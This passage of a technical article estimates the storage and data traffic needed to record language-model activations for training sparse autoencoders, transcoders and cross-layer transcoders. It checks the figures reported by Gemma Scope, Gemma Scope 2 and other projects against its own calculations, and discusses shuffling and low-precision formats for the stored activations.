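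Separate SAEs can be trained one at a time, because each learns from only one site. A team can record layer 1, train on it, delete the recording and move on to layer 2, using different text for each layer if it wants. For Llama 3.1 405B with 8 billion tokens per layer, peak storage is then 262 TB. The total traffic is still 33 PB, because every vector has to be transferred from the model to the SAE once.

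This saving in disk space requires extra computation, because the model has to process the text again for each layer. A run can stop at the layer it is recording, so 126 runs take about as much computation as 64 complete ones, whereas recording every layer at once requires only one complete run. Recording ten layers at a time is a compromise that needs 13 runs and 2.6 PB of disk space.

A CLT does not allow this, because its latents make predictions across layers. If the team has deleted layer 10 by the time layer 50 arrives, it can't compute the error. A crosscoder likewise needs all its chosen layers together, and a transcoder needs both its input and its output. The team could record the layers in separate runs over the same text, but it would have to keep them all until the last one arrived, so peak storage would be no lower.

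The team can divide a CLT's data by tokens instead. Ten million tokens of MLP inputs and outputs from Llama 3.1 405B take 83 TB. The team could receive this data, train on it, delete it and request the next ten million tokens. After 30 rounds, the CLT has been trained on 300 million tokens, and the total traffic is the same 2.48 PB. To keep each round varied, the team should shuffle the documents before the language model processes them.

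Deleting data works best when training uses each token once. If the team trains the CLT on all 300 million tokens five times in a mixed order, it must either store the full 2.48 PB or receive all of it five times, for 12.4 PB of traffic.

*Llama Scope* went furthest in avoiding storage. It generated activations during training and fed them immediately to the SAEs, so any activations needed again had to be recomputed. This suits a team that has the model and the SAE in the same data centre. If the model were at a company and the SAE at a university, the disks could be small, but the network connection would still have to carry every vector.

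## Do the sums reproduce the petabytes reported for Gemma Scope?

Gemma Scope is a good test of these calculations because Google DeepMind has published how much data it stored and nearly everything that determines that amount. Lieberum and colleagues give three figures for the 2024 release. Activations from 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB. Activations from the same number of tokens at every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models take up about 17 PiB. The whole project saved about 20 PiB.

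In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues compare the 20 PiB to a million copies of English Wikipedia. That is 22.5 GB per copy, so they presumably mean the compressed article text without images.

The Gemma Scope team wrote the activations to hard drives as uncompressed raw bytes in 32-bit precision, in files of 10 to 20 GiB each, which makes between one and two million files. The total size in bytes should therefore be four times the number of values. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report, lists the model dimensions needed to calculate that number.

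| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Heads × head size | 8 × 256 = 2,048 | 16 × 256 = 4,096 | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| Layers in Gemma Scope | all | all | 3 |

The third row gives the length of the vector at Gemma Scope's attention site. This vector is a little shorter than the residual stream vector in the 2B model and a little longer in the 9B model.

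### One site of Gemma 2 9B

For the residual stream or the MLP output of one layer, the calculation is:

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 3,584 values × 4 bytes = 114.7 TB = 104 TiB

This is 4% more than the reported 100 TiB, which is a round number. The agreement is close enough to rule out the most likely mistakes, since either storing bf16 or recording only 4 billion tokens would have given 52 TiB.

### Every site of the two smaller models

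Gemma Scope covers three sites in each of the 42 layers of the 9B model and the 26 layers of the 2B model, or 204 sites in total. The sums below use 8 billion tokens per site.

| Site | Layers | Values per token, all layers | Size in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, residual stream | 42 | 150,528 | 4.28 PiB |
| 9B, MLP output | 42 | 150,528 | 4.28 PiB |
| 9B, attention heads | 42 | 172,032 | 4.89 PiB |
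| 2B, residual stream | 26 | 59,904 | 1.70 PiB |
| 2B, MLP output | 26 | 59,904 | 1.70 PiB |
| 2B, attention heads | 26 | 53,248 | 1.51 PiB |
| Total | | 646,144 | 18.4 PiB (20.7 PB) |

Assuming that every site has the model's width gives 17.9 PiB. This undercounts the 9B model by 0.6 PiB and overcounts the 2B model by 0.2 PiB, so the errors partly cancel.

Both results are higher than the reported 17 PiB, the more exact one by 8%. Rounding could explain the difference, because the reported total may be based on the paper's own rounded figure for each site. If each site of the 9B model takes 100 TiB instead of 104, and each site of the 2B model takes 64 TiB in proportion to its width, the total is 17.2 PiB.

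Alternatively, the recordings may have covered slightly fewer than 8 billion tokens. If the 8 billion included the padding and markers that the team left out, the team would have stored fewer vectors, and 7.4 billion per site would take up 17 PiB. The paper doesn't include the calculation, so either explanation is a guess.

The total also shows that different SAEs shared their data. At every site of both models, the team trained one size of SAE on 4 billion tokens and a larger size on 8 billion. Recording separate data for each size would have required 12 billion tokens per site, or 27.5 PiB across all sites, which is more than the whole project stored. The team also trained several versions of each size with different numbers of active latents, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. The paper describes a system of servers that let many training jobs share the data as it was read from disk.

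### From 17 to 20 PiB

Lieberum and colleagues give three reasons why the full amount was higher than 17 PiB: some SAEs needed 16 billion tokens, some were for the 27B model, and the team kept a generous buffer of extra tokens. The release also includes SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and transcoders for the 2B model. Both probably needed their own recordings. The sizes below follow from the layers and token counts in the paper.

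| Additional recording | Tokens | Size in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream for the largest dictionaries, three layers each in the 2B and 9B models | 8 billion more | 0.50 PiB |
| Residual stream of the 27B model, three layers | 8 billion | 0.39 PiB |
| Residual stream of the instruction-tuned 9B model, three layers | 8 billion | 0.31 PiB |
| MLP inputs of the 2B model for transcoders, 26 layers | 4 billion | 0.85 PiB |
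| Total | | 2.05 PiB |

The largest dictionaries, with about a million latents, were all trained on the residual stream, at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The main recording already included 8 billion tokens for these sites, so only the second 8 billion count as extra.

The 27B model accounts for little of the total because the team recorded only its residual stream, after layers 10, 22 and 34. Each recording takes 147 TB. Recording three sites in every layer, as the team did for the two smaller models, would have taken 17.4 PiB for the 27B model's 46 layers and nearly doubled the total.

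The instruction-tuned model has the same dimensions as the ordinary 9B model but different weights, so the same text produces different vectors, and the team had to run this model and record its vectors too. They reused the documents, formatting each one as a user's message in a chat, with the model about to reply.

The size of the transcoder data is the least certain figure. Transcoders need MLP inputs as well as outputs, and the main recording contains only the outputs. The 0.85 PiB estimate for the inputs assumes 4 billion tokens, because the paper lists the transcoders next to the dictionaries trained on that many. It also assumes that the team could match each new input to the output already recorded for the same token. The activations were shuffled in groups of about a million, so this would work only if both recordings used the same order. If the team recorded the outputs again, the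 transcoders needed 1.7 PiB.

Adding 2.05 PiB to the calculated 18.4 PiB gives 20.4 PiB, slightly more than the reported total even without a buffer of spare tokens. Adding it to the paper's own 17 PiB gives 19.1 PiB, which leaves 0.9 PiB for the buffer, or about 5% of the main recording. Both results are compatible with "about 20 PiB", so the sums don't determine how large the buffer was. A buffer of 10% or more is hard to fit into that total unless the main recording was closer to 17 PiB than to 18.4, or the transcoders needed less than the table assumes.

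In bf16, the whole project would have taken about 10 PiB (11.3 PB), and the main recording of the 2B and 9B models would have taken 9.2 PiB.

The 20 PiB may never have been stored all at once. The paper describes it as the amount saved, and the team could have deleted each site's recording after training on it. But Lieberum and colleagues valued being able to retrain SAEs whenever they wanted, which is a reason to keep the recordings for some time.

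### What did the 110 PB for Gemma Scope 2 contain?

According to Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored approximately 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The technical paper describes the sites and the dictionaries but gives neither a token count nor a breakdown of the storage. The token count and storage breakdown below are therefore inferred from the dimensions of the Gemma 3 models.

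The announcement refers to "data" rather than activations, but the trained parameters can't account for much of it. A trillion parameters at four bytes each take up 4 TB, which is 0.004% of 110 PB. Even a hundred intermediate copies of all the parameters, each with the two extra values per parameter that the training algorithm keeps, would take up only 1.2 PB, so nearly all of the 110 PB must be activations.

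The team trained SAEs on the same three sites as before and added transcoders, which need the MLP input as a fourth site. They covered every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, including the 27B model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, lists the layers and widths of the four larger models. The width of the attention site again depends on the number and size of the heads. For example, the *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* entry in the Gemma documentation gives the 4B model eight heads of size 256.

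| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Width | Attention heads' output | fp32 bytes per token, four sites | Size at 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 1,024 | 0.21 MB | 2.3 PB |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 0.47 MB | 5.1 PB |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 2,048 | 1.32 MB | 14.6 PB |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 4,096 | 3.00 MB | 33.0 PB |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 4,096 | 5.02 MB | 55.2 PB |
| All five | 188 | | | 10.01 MB | 110.2 PB |

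(The attention figure for the 12B model assumes 16 heads. Using the model's width instead would change the total by about half a percent.)

For the 27B model, three sites have 5,376 values and one has 4,096, so each layer has 20,224 values. Over 62 layers and at four bytes per value, that makes 5.02 MB. Running one token through all five models produces 10.01 MB, and

110 PB ÷ 10.01 MB ≈ 11 billion tokens per model

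The first release provides a check on this division because its token count is known. The three sites in the 2B and 9B models produce 2.58 MB per token, and 20 PiB divided by 2.58 MB is 8.7 billion tokens. The actual count for most sites was 8 billion. The estimate is 9% too high because it counts the additional recordings as extra tokens at every site. The 11 billion estimate for Gemma Scope 2 is probably also too high.

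### How firm is the estimate of 11 billion?

The estimate depends on the number format, the number of sites and the number of models.

| What the 110 PB covers | Tokens per model in fp32 | Tokens per model in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites, five models | 14.8 billion | 29.6 billion |
| Four sites, five models | 11.0 billion | 22.0 billion |
| Five sites, five models | 8.7 billion | 17.5 billion |
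| Four sites, ten models | 5.5 billion | 11.0 billion |

The three-site row would apply if the team did not store the MLP inputs. The five-site row would apply if the transcoders needed their own copy of the MLP outputs, for example because they predict the output before a normalisation step and the SAEs train on it after that step.

There is some evidence for fp32. McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept the first release's training method and discuss only the parts that differ, and they don't mention a change in precision. By the same reasoning, the main token budget may have stayed at 8 billion, which would come to 80 PB for four sites in five models.

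The 110 PB in the announcement may also have been pebibytes, the unit used for the total in the first release. In that case, the total would be 124 PB, and the estimate for four sites and five models would rise to 12.4 billion tokens.

The number of models is the hardest part to settle. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the interpretability team, counts ten models, because each of the five sizes has a base and an instruction-tuned version. Both versions have SAEs and transcoders at every layer. The two versions of a model have the same dimensions, so a token's activations take up the same space in either, and the 11 billion tokens can be read as the combined total for a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

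The two versions are unlikely to have had equal shares. McDougall and colleagues made the instruction-tuned SAEs by continuing to train the finished base-model SAEs on chats, which should take fewer tokens than training from scratch.

A budget like that of the first release would leave room to record activations from the instruction-tuned models. The main recording would take 80 PB. The release also has dictionaries with about a million latents for the residual stream at four layers of each model. If training these again took 16 billion tokens, their activations would add 1.7 PB. That leaves about 28 PB, enough for 2.8 billion tokens from each instruction-tuned model.

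The chats alone probably did not fill that space. The team took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies. The larger dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has about a million conversations, so 2.8 billion tokens would require about 2,800 tokens per conversation. That is possible with long replies or several replies to each prompt, but part of the 28 PB may well have gone to spare tokens or a larger budget for the base models.

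The remaining parts of the release hardly affect the estimate. The crosscoders cover four layers of the residual stream, which the team had to record for the SAEs anyway. The CLTs use the same MLP inputs and outputs as the transcoders, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models. Even a separate recording of 8 billion tokens for the CLTs, with all layers in matching order, would take only 2.7 PB. For a few SAEs, the team added a short final phase of training that measured how the Gemma model's predictions changed, so they had to run the model rather than rely on a stored recording.

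### Why the second release was five times as large

The total grew from 22.5 PB to 110 PB, mostly because the number of values recorded per token rose from 646,144 to about 2.5 million. The residual streams of the five Gemma 3 models alone have 646,144 values per token, which is by coincidence the same number as all three sites in the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Adding the other three sites roughly quadruples the number of values per token.

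The 27B model accounts for half of the new total. In the first release, the largest model contributed only three of more than 200 recordings. The three smallest Gemma 3 models together make up a fifth of the new total and the fourth site makes up about a quarter, so dropping that site would have saved more than leaving out those models.

The rest of the growth, a factor of about 1.26, comes from the increase from 8.7 to 11 billion tokens between the two estimates. The instruction-tuned models could account for this increase even if the budget for the base models did not change.

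### The same recipe for Llama 3.1 405B

The original recipe for Gemma 2 2B and 9B was three sites in every layer, 8 billion tokens and fp32. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives:

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 378 vectors × 16,384 values × 4 bytes = 198 PB = 176 PiB

Dictionaries with a million latents at three layers would add 1.6 PB, for a total of about 200 PB. That is nearly nine times what Gemma Scope saved and 1.8 times the figure for Gemma Scope 2.

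Llama 3.1 405B has 34 times as many parameters as the 2B and 9B models combined, but it produces only 9.6 times as many bytes per token at these sites, because a dense model's parameter count grows with the square of its width.

| Recipe | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope: three sites, 8 billion tokens, fp32 | 198 PB | 44 PB |
| The same in bf16 | 99 PB | 22 PB |
| Gemma Scope 2, as inferred: four sites, 11 billion tokens, fp32 | 363 PB | 80 PB |
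| The same in bf16 | 182 PB | 40 PB |
| Gemma Scope's treatment of its 27B model: three residual layers, 8 billion tokens, fp32 | 1.6 PB | 0.7 PB |

The figures for Kimi K2 use its attention output before the last matrix is applied, as both Gemma Scope releases did. Although Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, it would need less storage under either full recipe than Google DeepMind reports for Gemma Scope 2. In bf16, the original recipe would take 22 PB, almost exactly as much as the first Gemma Scope took.

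A large company can therefore afford storage on this scale, at least for a narrow model. The last row is more realistic for an outside researcher. Three layers of Llama 3.1 405B at the full 8 billion tokens take up 7% as much space as the first Gemma Scope, or half of that in bf16.

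## Do the sums match what other projects report?

Gemma Scope tests the formula on only one family of models, and its team stored every value in fp32. Several other projects have published figures for models of very different widths. Goodfire gives the size of its recording of Kimi K2 Thinking, and Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes an early SAE dataset. Koriagin et al. and Draye et al. give the size of their training data.

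Two more figures come from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses a large model's next tokens. Draft models often learn from the large model's activations, so their developers face the same storage problem. The figures are in PyTorch's article on Kimi K2.5 and in *Train Eagle-3 Model Offline*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

| Project | Model | Tokens | Values per token | Predicted at two bytes per value | Reported |
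|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | 7,168 | 43.0 TB | about 33 TB, compressed |
| Anthropic | one-layer model | 100 billion | 512 | 102 TB | 100 TB |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.28 billion | 4,096 | 10.5 TB | 9.54 TiB (10.5 TB) |
| vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 million | 16,384 | 1.68 TB | about 1.6 TB |
| PyTorch | Kimi K2.5 | 131,072 | 28,672 | 7.5 GB | about 7.0 GiB (7.5 GB) |
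| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 300 million | 65,536 | 39.3 TB | about 20 TB |

The four middle rows agree to within about 5%. All four reported figures appear to be calculations of the same kind as ours, so the agreement confirms what each project records, but not how large the files turned out to be. Goodfire's figure, by contrast, is for files on disk.

### One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking

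Goodfire recorded the residual stream after a single layer, so each token produced one vector:

3 × 10⁹ tokens × 7,168 values × 2 bytes = 43.0 TB

The reported 33 TB is 23% less, or 11,000 bytes per vector instead of 14,336. Goodfire doesn't name the number format or compression method, but the simplest explanation is a 16-bit format with mild compression. In int8, the vectors would have taken only 21.5 TB before compression. In fp32, they would have taken 86 TB, and compression would have had to remove more than 60% of that.

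The harvest ran on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so all ten needed 3 × 10⁹ tokens ÷ 140,000 tokens per second ≈ 21,400 seconds, just under the six hours that Goodfire reports. A simpler program on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

Part of this speed comes from recording activations on finished texts. A model can process many tokens of an existing text at once, but generating text is much slower because it must finish each token before starting the next. Goodfire therefore prepared all the texts in advance, including any that a model had to generate, and recorded activations only while Kimi K2 processed them.

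The other part comes from how the vectors leave the GPU. A GPU that had to wait for each vector to reach the disk would spend much of its time idle, so Goodfire split the job into stages that run at their own speeds:

1. The GPU copies the vectors into a reserved area of its own memory, which takes very little time, and carries on with the model's next computation.
2. The program adds a short note to a queue in the machine's main memory. The note records where the vectors are, which text they belong to and how to tell when the copy is complete.
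3. A separate process waits for the copy to finish and then moves the vectors to a part of main memory that the operating system has locked in place. The hardware can transfer data to locked memory faster and without holding up the GPU.
4. Another process sorts the vectors by text, adds their positions, compresses them and writes them to disk.

At 14,000 tokens per second, one machine produces 200 MB of uncompressed vectors per second from a single layer, which is a modest load for a modern disk. Recording all 61 layers at the same speed would produce 12.2 GB per second, or almost 100 Gbit/s if sent straight over a network. At that rate, the last two stages might no longer keep up.

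### Anthropic's 100 TB and the problem of shuffling

Anthropic's dataset dates from 2023, when its researchers were working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE paper about a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dataset had 100 billion data points of 1 KB each. This size matches the MLP activations, since 512 values at two bytes each take up 1,024 bytes. It doesn't match the residual stream, which at the usual ratio of four neurons to one residual value would be 128 values wide and take up only 512 bytes even in fp32.

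The same 100 TB would hold one activation vector per token for about 3 billion tokens from Llama 3.1 405B or 7 billion from Kimi K2.

By this point, the researchers were finding it harder to shuffle the data than to store it. Neighbouring activations usually come from the same document and are similar. An SAE trained on them in their original order would receive thousands of vectors from a cookery page, then thousands from a court judgment, and could learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling is easy when the data fits into one machine's memory, but 100 TB is far too large for that.

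Anthropic's first method for shuffling the dataset was to run many jobs in parallel. Each job read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled version, so K jobs read the dataset K times. If each job could hold 100 GB in memory, shuffling 100 TB would take 1,000 jobs and read 100 PB in total. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

The replacement works in several passes, each of which reads the data only once. In one pass, N jobs each read a different 1/N of the dataset, shuffle it and deal it out into K files. The first files from all the jobs form the first 1/K of the final dataset, the second files form the next 1/K, and so on. Each vector is now in the right part, but each part still has to be shuffled, so one large shuffle has become K shuffles, each K times smaller. (The post gives the number of shuffles as N, but it must be K for the parts to add up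 to the whole dataset.) If a part fits into memory, a job can finish shuffling it there. Otherwise the team runs another pass on it.

In Anthropic's example, each job holds 100 GB and writes 100 files. For a dataset of 100 TB, the first pass leaves 100 parts of 1 TB each, and the second leaves 10,000 parts of 10 GB each. The third pass shuffles each 10 GB part in memory. The jobs read 300 TB in total instead of 100 PB. Three passes are enough for up to 1 PB, and four for up to 100 PB.

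| Export for Llama 3.1 405B, 8 billion tokens, bf16 | Size | Passes | Data read while shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 262 TB | 3 | 786 TB |
| Residual stream, every layer | 33.0 PB | 4 | 132 PB |
| MLP input and output, every layer | 66.1 PB | 4 | 264 PB |

Shuffling doesn't change the final size of an export, but each pass writes a new copy of the data. The team needs twice the disk space during the shuffle unless it deletes the old files as it goes. A researcher with limited storage can avoid this by asking the company to shuffle the activations before sending them. For a CLT, the shuffle has to keep each token's vectors from all layers together as a single record.

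Anthropic also saves activations for a separate set of 100 million tokens in cloud storage, which researchers use to find the texts where a latent is most active and work out what it represents. They also check how active the latent is on the words around each example, so they need to know which vectors were neighbours in the original text. A shuffled training set without position records lacks that information. The separate set is small compared with the training set. One of the same size would take 3.3 TB for one site of Llama 3.1 405B and 1.4 TB for one site of Kimi K2.

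### Draft models for speculative decoding

The figures from vLLM and PyTorch are both for EAGLE-3, a common method of training draft models. It takes four vectors per token, three from intermediate layers and one from the end of the large model.

Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so four vectors per token take up 4 × 4,096 × 2 = 32,768 bytes. For 50,000 samples with an average length of 1,024 tokens, that comes to 1.68 TB, or 1.53 TiB. The vLLM guide estimates about 1.6 TB. One vector from Llama 3.1 405B is also 32,768 bytes, so training a draft model for the 8B model takes as much storage per token as training an SAE on the 405B model.

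Further down, the same guide estimates about 13 TB for 50,000 samples. This estimate uses 8,192 tokens per sample, which the guide labels as the average but is actually the maximum length in its example. vLLM's *Train a Speculator*, a newer version of the guide, keeps only this larger estimate. Anyone whose samples average 1,024 tokens would set aside eight times too much space. The formula in both versions also includes a factor of four labeled "num_layers", which is actually the number of recorded vectors. A reader who entered the model's 32 layers instead would overestimate by another factor of eight.

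Sample length matters just as much for Kimi K2.5. The PyTorch article gives 7.0 GB for a sample of 131,072 tokens and estimates 700 TB for 100,000 such samples. The exact total is 752 TB (684 TiB). The article's estimate is lower because its 7.0 GB is a binary figure (7.0 GiB) that it multiplies as if it were decimal.

The real training run had 600,000 samples, which would have taken up 4.5 PB at full length. But they contained only 6 billion tokens, or about 10,000 per sample, so their activations came to:

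6 × 10⁹ tokens × 57,344 bytes = 344 TB

PyTorch's software streamed these vectors to the draft model without storing them on disk. Their total size is three times that of the activations from one site of Kimi K2 over 8 billion tokens. Software for moving this much activation data between groups of machines therefore already exists outside interpretability, but both groups here belonged to the same training system.

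LMSYS's *SpecForge* (2025), which announces another tool for training draft models, provides a looser check. It puts the activations for two public chat datasets, UltraChat and ShareGPT, at about 12 TB. The tool's documentation, SpecForge's *Training*, repeats the figure, but neither source gives the model or the number of tokens. LMSYS trained draft models on 320,000 samples from these datasets. If the 12 TB covers the same samples, with four vectors per token from an 8-billion-parameter Llama (the documentation's example model), the average sample has about 1,140 tokens. That is plausible because it is close to vLLM's 1,024, but a wider model with shorter samples would fit the 12 TB equally well.

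### The missing half of the CLT-Forge cache

The only large disagreement is in CLT-Forge. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and a CLT needs the MLP input and output of every layer. For 300 million tokens, the formula gives:

3 × 10⁸ tokens × 32 vectors × 2,048 values × 2 bytes = 39.3 TB

Draye and colleagues report roughly 20 TB before compression. That is about 66,700 bytes per token, enough for 16 vectors in a 16-bit format, or one per layer.

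Any one of three mistakes or omissions would give 19.7 TB. The estimate may include only one of the two sites, although the paper's overview shows the software saving both. It may count one byte per value, although the paper describes its savings relative to a 16-bit format. Or the cache may have held only 150 million tokens, and the CLT was trained on them twice. The paper does not break down the 20 TB, so the factor of two remains unexplained.

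Draye and colleagues report that int8 compression shrank their cache fivefold, from 20 TB to around 4 TB, and elsewhere they give a range of four- to sevenfold for int8. If the cache had started at 39.3 TB, the reduction would be almost tenfold, well outside that range. This is a small clue that the two reported sizes were measured on the same basis, so whatever halved the first probably halved the second as well. If both leave out one site, for example, the complete int8 cache would have taken up about 8 TB.

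The difference matters when scaling up from CLT-Forge to a larger model. Extrapolating from the reported 20 TB suggests that a CLT for Llama 3.1 405B with 300 million tokens would need about 1.26 PB, while the formula gives 2.48 PB. The larger figure is safer for planning because training a CLT requires both the inputs and the outputs.

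## How many bits per value are enough?

Storing 8 bits per value instead of 16 halves the size of an export. An export wastes space if it stores more digits than the model computed. Storing fewer loses information, and how much that matters depends on the format and on how the researcher uses the data.

### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign and divides the rest between the exponent, which sets the scale, and the significand, which holds the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer steps.

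| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.39% |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| fp8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6.25% |

(The bit counts for the first three rows come from Higham's *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), and the last two columns from *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025). There are several versions of fp8, and the last row describes a common one.)

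Since bf16 and fp32 have the same number of exponent bits, fp32 can hold every bf16 value exactly. The conversion adds 16 zero bits to the end of the number, as Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* explains. If a model computes a vector in bf16, these added zeros make up half of an fp32 file of that vector. For the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B at every layer and 8 billion tokens, they would take up 33 PB.

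This holds only if the vector is already in bf16 at the hook site. Google's TPUs, for example, multiply bf16 numbers but add up the products in fp32, and some software keeps the residual stream in fp32 while the blocks compute in bf16. A researcher should therefore check the vector's format at the moment of recording.

fp16 has a narrower range than bf16 and can't hold values above 65,504, so large activations can overflow. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of Gemma 3 12B overflowed in fp16, and the software returned "not a number" for all 1,444 test scores of three 12B models, without any error message. Other models stay far below the limit. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports no value above 1,024 in its tests. If a model runs in bf16, storing its activations in bf16 avoids the overflow risk.

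The last digits of a 16-bit activation are partly noise. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the residual stream of a 1.1-billion-parameter model run in bf16 and in fp16. The two versions differed by 0.4% at the first layer and by less than 1.3% at every later one. A compressed copy with an error of 0.5% can therefore be closer to the original recording than a second run of the same model in another 16-bit format.

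### Integers and scale factors

An integer format stores each value as a whole number of steps. In the simplest version, the largest value in a group sets the size of the step:

step = (largest absolute value in the group) ÷ q

level = value ÷ step, rounded to the nearest whole number

decoded value = level × step

Here q is 127 for int8 and 7 for int4. The file contains the levels and one step size, or scale factor, per group. A floating-point format has finer steps for small numbers than for large ones, but an integer format uses the same step for the whole group, so one very large value makes the step too coarse for the others.

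The natural way to group activations is by token, with one scale factor for each token's vector. This works badly if some channels have much larger values than others. A channel is one of the d positions in the vector, such as the 500th value of every token. In the following example, a vector has four channels, and the first is always close to 700.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
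|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 703 | 2.8 | −0.84 | 0.17 |
| Plain int4: level | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain int4: decoded | 703 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the channel | 690 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the channel | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standardized value | 0.65 | 1.4 | −0.84 | 0.34 |
| Standardized int4: level | 3 | 7 | −4 | 2 |
| Standardized int4: decoded | 702 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

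In plain int4, the step is 703 ÷ 7 ≈ 100, so every value below 50 becomes zero. The only value left is the one that hardly changes from token to token. Plain int8 does little better here. Its step is 5.5, so channel 2 becomes 5.5 and the last two channels become zero.

To standardize a channel, the software subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on a sample of tokens. The largest value in the example is then 1.4, the step is 0.2, and all four channels survive rounding. The reader of the file reverses the calculation. The means and standard deviations are the same for every token, so storing them takes almost no extra space. For one site of Llama 3.1 405B, they take up 131 kB in fp32.

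Another remedy is to store the large channels separately in 16 bits. *LLM.int8()* (2022) used a method of this kind to run language models with 8-bit arithmetic. Plain 8-bit scaling had worked for small models but not for larger ones. With it, a model with 13 billion parameters predicted text worse than one with 6.7 billion. Storing the large channels separately restored the full quality.

### Where the very large values come from

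Researchers call the most extreme values massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they occur in a few channels for a few tokens and often exceed ordinary values by several orders of magnitude. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they stay until a late block cancels them by adding equal values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the MLP of layer 7 and disappear only in the last two of the model's 36 layers. They therefore affect most hook sites in the residual stream.

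*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger for massive activations to a single channel in the input of one MLP block. When that channel's value is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the block's output contains massive activations. The channel's position is fixed for each model.

Future models may not all have massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation steps, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models were given a separate protected channel for their answers, the massive activations reappeared inside it. Anyone preparing an export from a closed model should measure the channels first.

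*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes tokens whose whole vector is unusually long from channels that are large even for ordinary tokens. Standardizing each channel handles the large channels, but rare massive tokens can distort the means and standard deviations it uses. Suppose a channel is around 1 for most tokens and 10,000 for one token in a thousand. Its mean is then about 11 and its standard deviation about 316, so the ordinary values become about −0.03 and round to zero. The means and standard deviations should therefore come from a sample without those massive tokens.

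Leaving out the first token of each text is sometimes enough to keep a single direction from dominating the variance in the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance with the first token included and 3% without it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share was still 99.7% after the first token was excluded.

### Retraining SAEs on compressed activations

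The most direct test of a storage format is to train an SAE on the compressed data and compare it with an SAE trained on the original. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) did this for layer 6 of GPT-2 small (width 768) and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B (width 2,048).

For each site, Yeung ran the model once, saved the residual stream in fp32, and made every compressed version from this master copy. SAEs with the same random seed saw the same tokens in the same order, so only the stored values differed between them. The GPT-2 cache had 20 million tokens. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, of which the 32 largest were active for each token. They trained on about 33 million examples, counting repeats.

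A latent counted as recovered if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some latent in the other SAE on 500,000 held-out tokens. The comparison covered only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary.

Retraining on identical data with the same seed reproduced the SAE exactly, so the maximum is 100%. Changing only the seed gave a lower reference point, because SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn noticeably different dictionaries. Researchers accept this variation whenever they train a single SAE, so a format that loses fewer latents than a new seed does less damage than they already accept.

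| Format | Bytes per token (GPT-2) | GPT-2, layer 6 | Pythia, layer 8 | Pythia, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 53% | 43% | 38% |
| int8, plain | 772 | 47% | 33% | 28% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 388 | 38% | 26% | 26% |
| int4, standardized only | 388 | 38% | | |
| New seed, fp32 data | 3,072 | 23% | 16% | 18% |
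| int4, plain | 388 | 16% | 3% | 1% |

(The GPT-2 figures are averages over three seeds, except for plain int8. The Pythia figures for compressed formats come from one seed.)

Pythia ran in bf16, so its fp16 file contained the same values as the fp32 master and gave an identical SAE. GPT-2 ran in fp32, and rounding its activations to 16 bits did change the result. With the same seed, fp16 recovered 61% of latents and bf16 recovered 56%. Whether the usual advice to store 16 bits holds therefore depends on the precision the model ran in.

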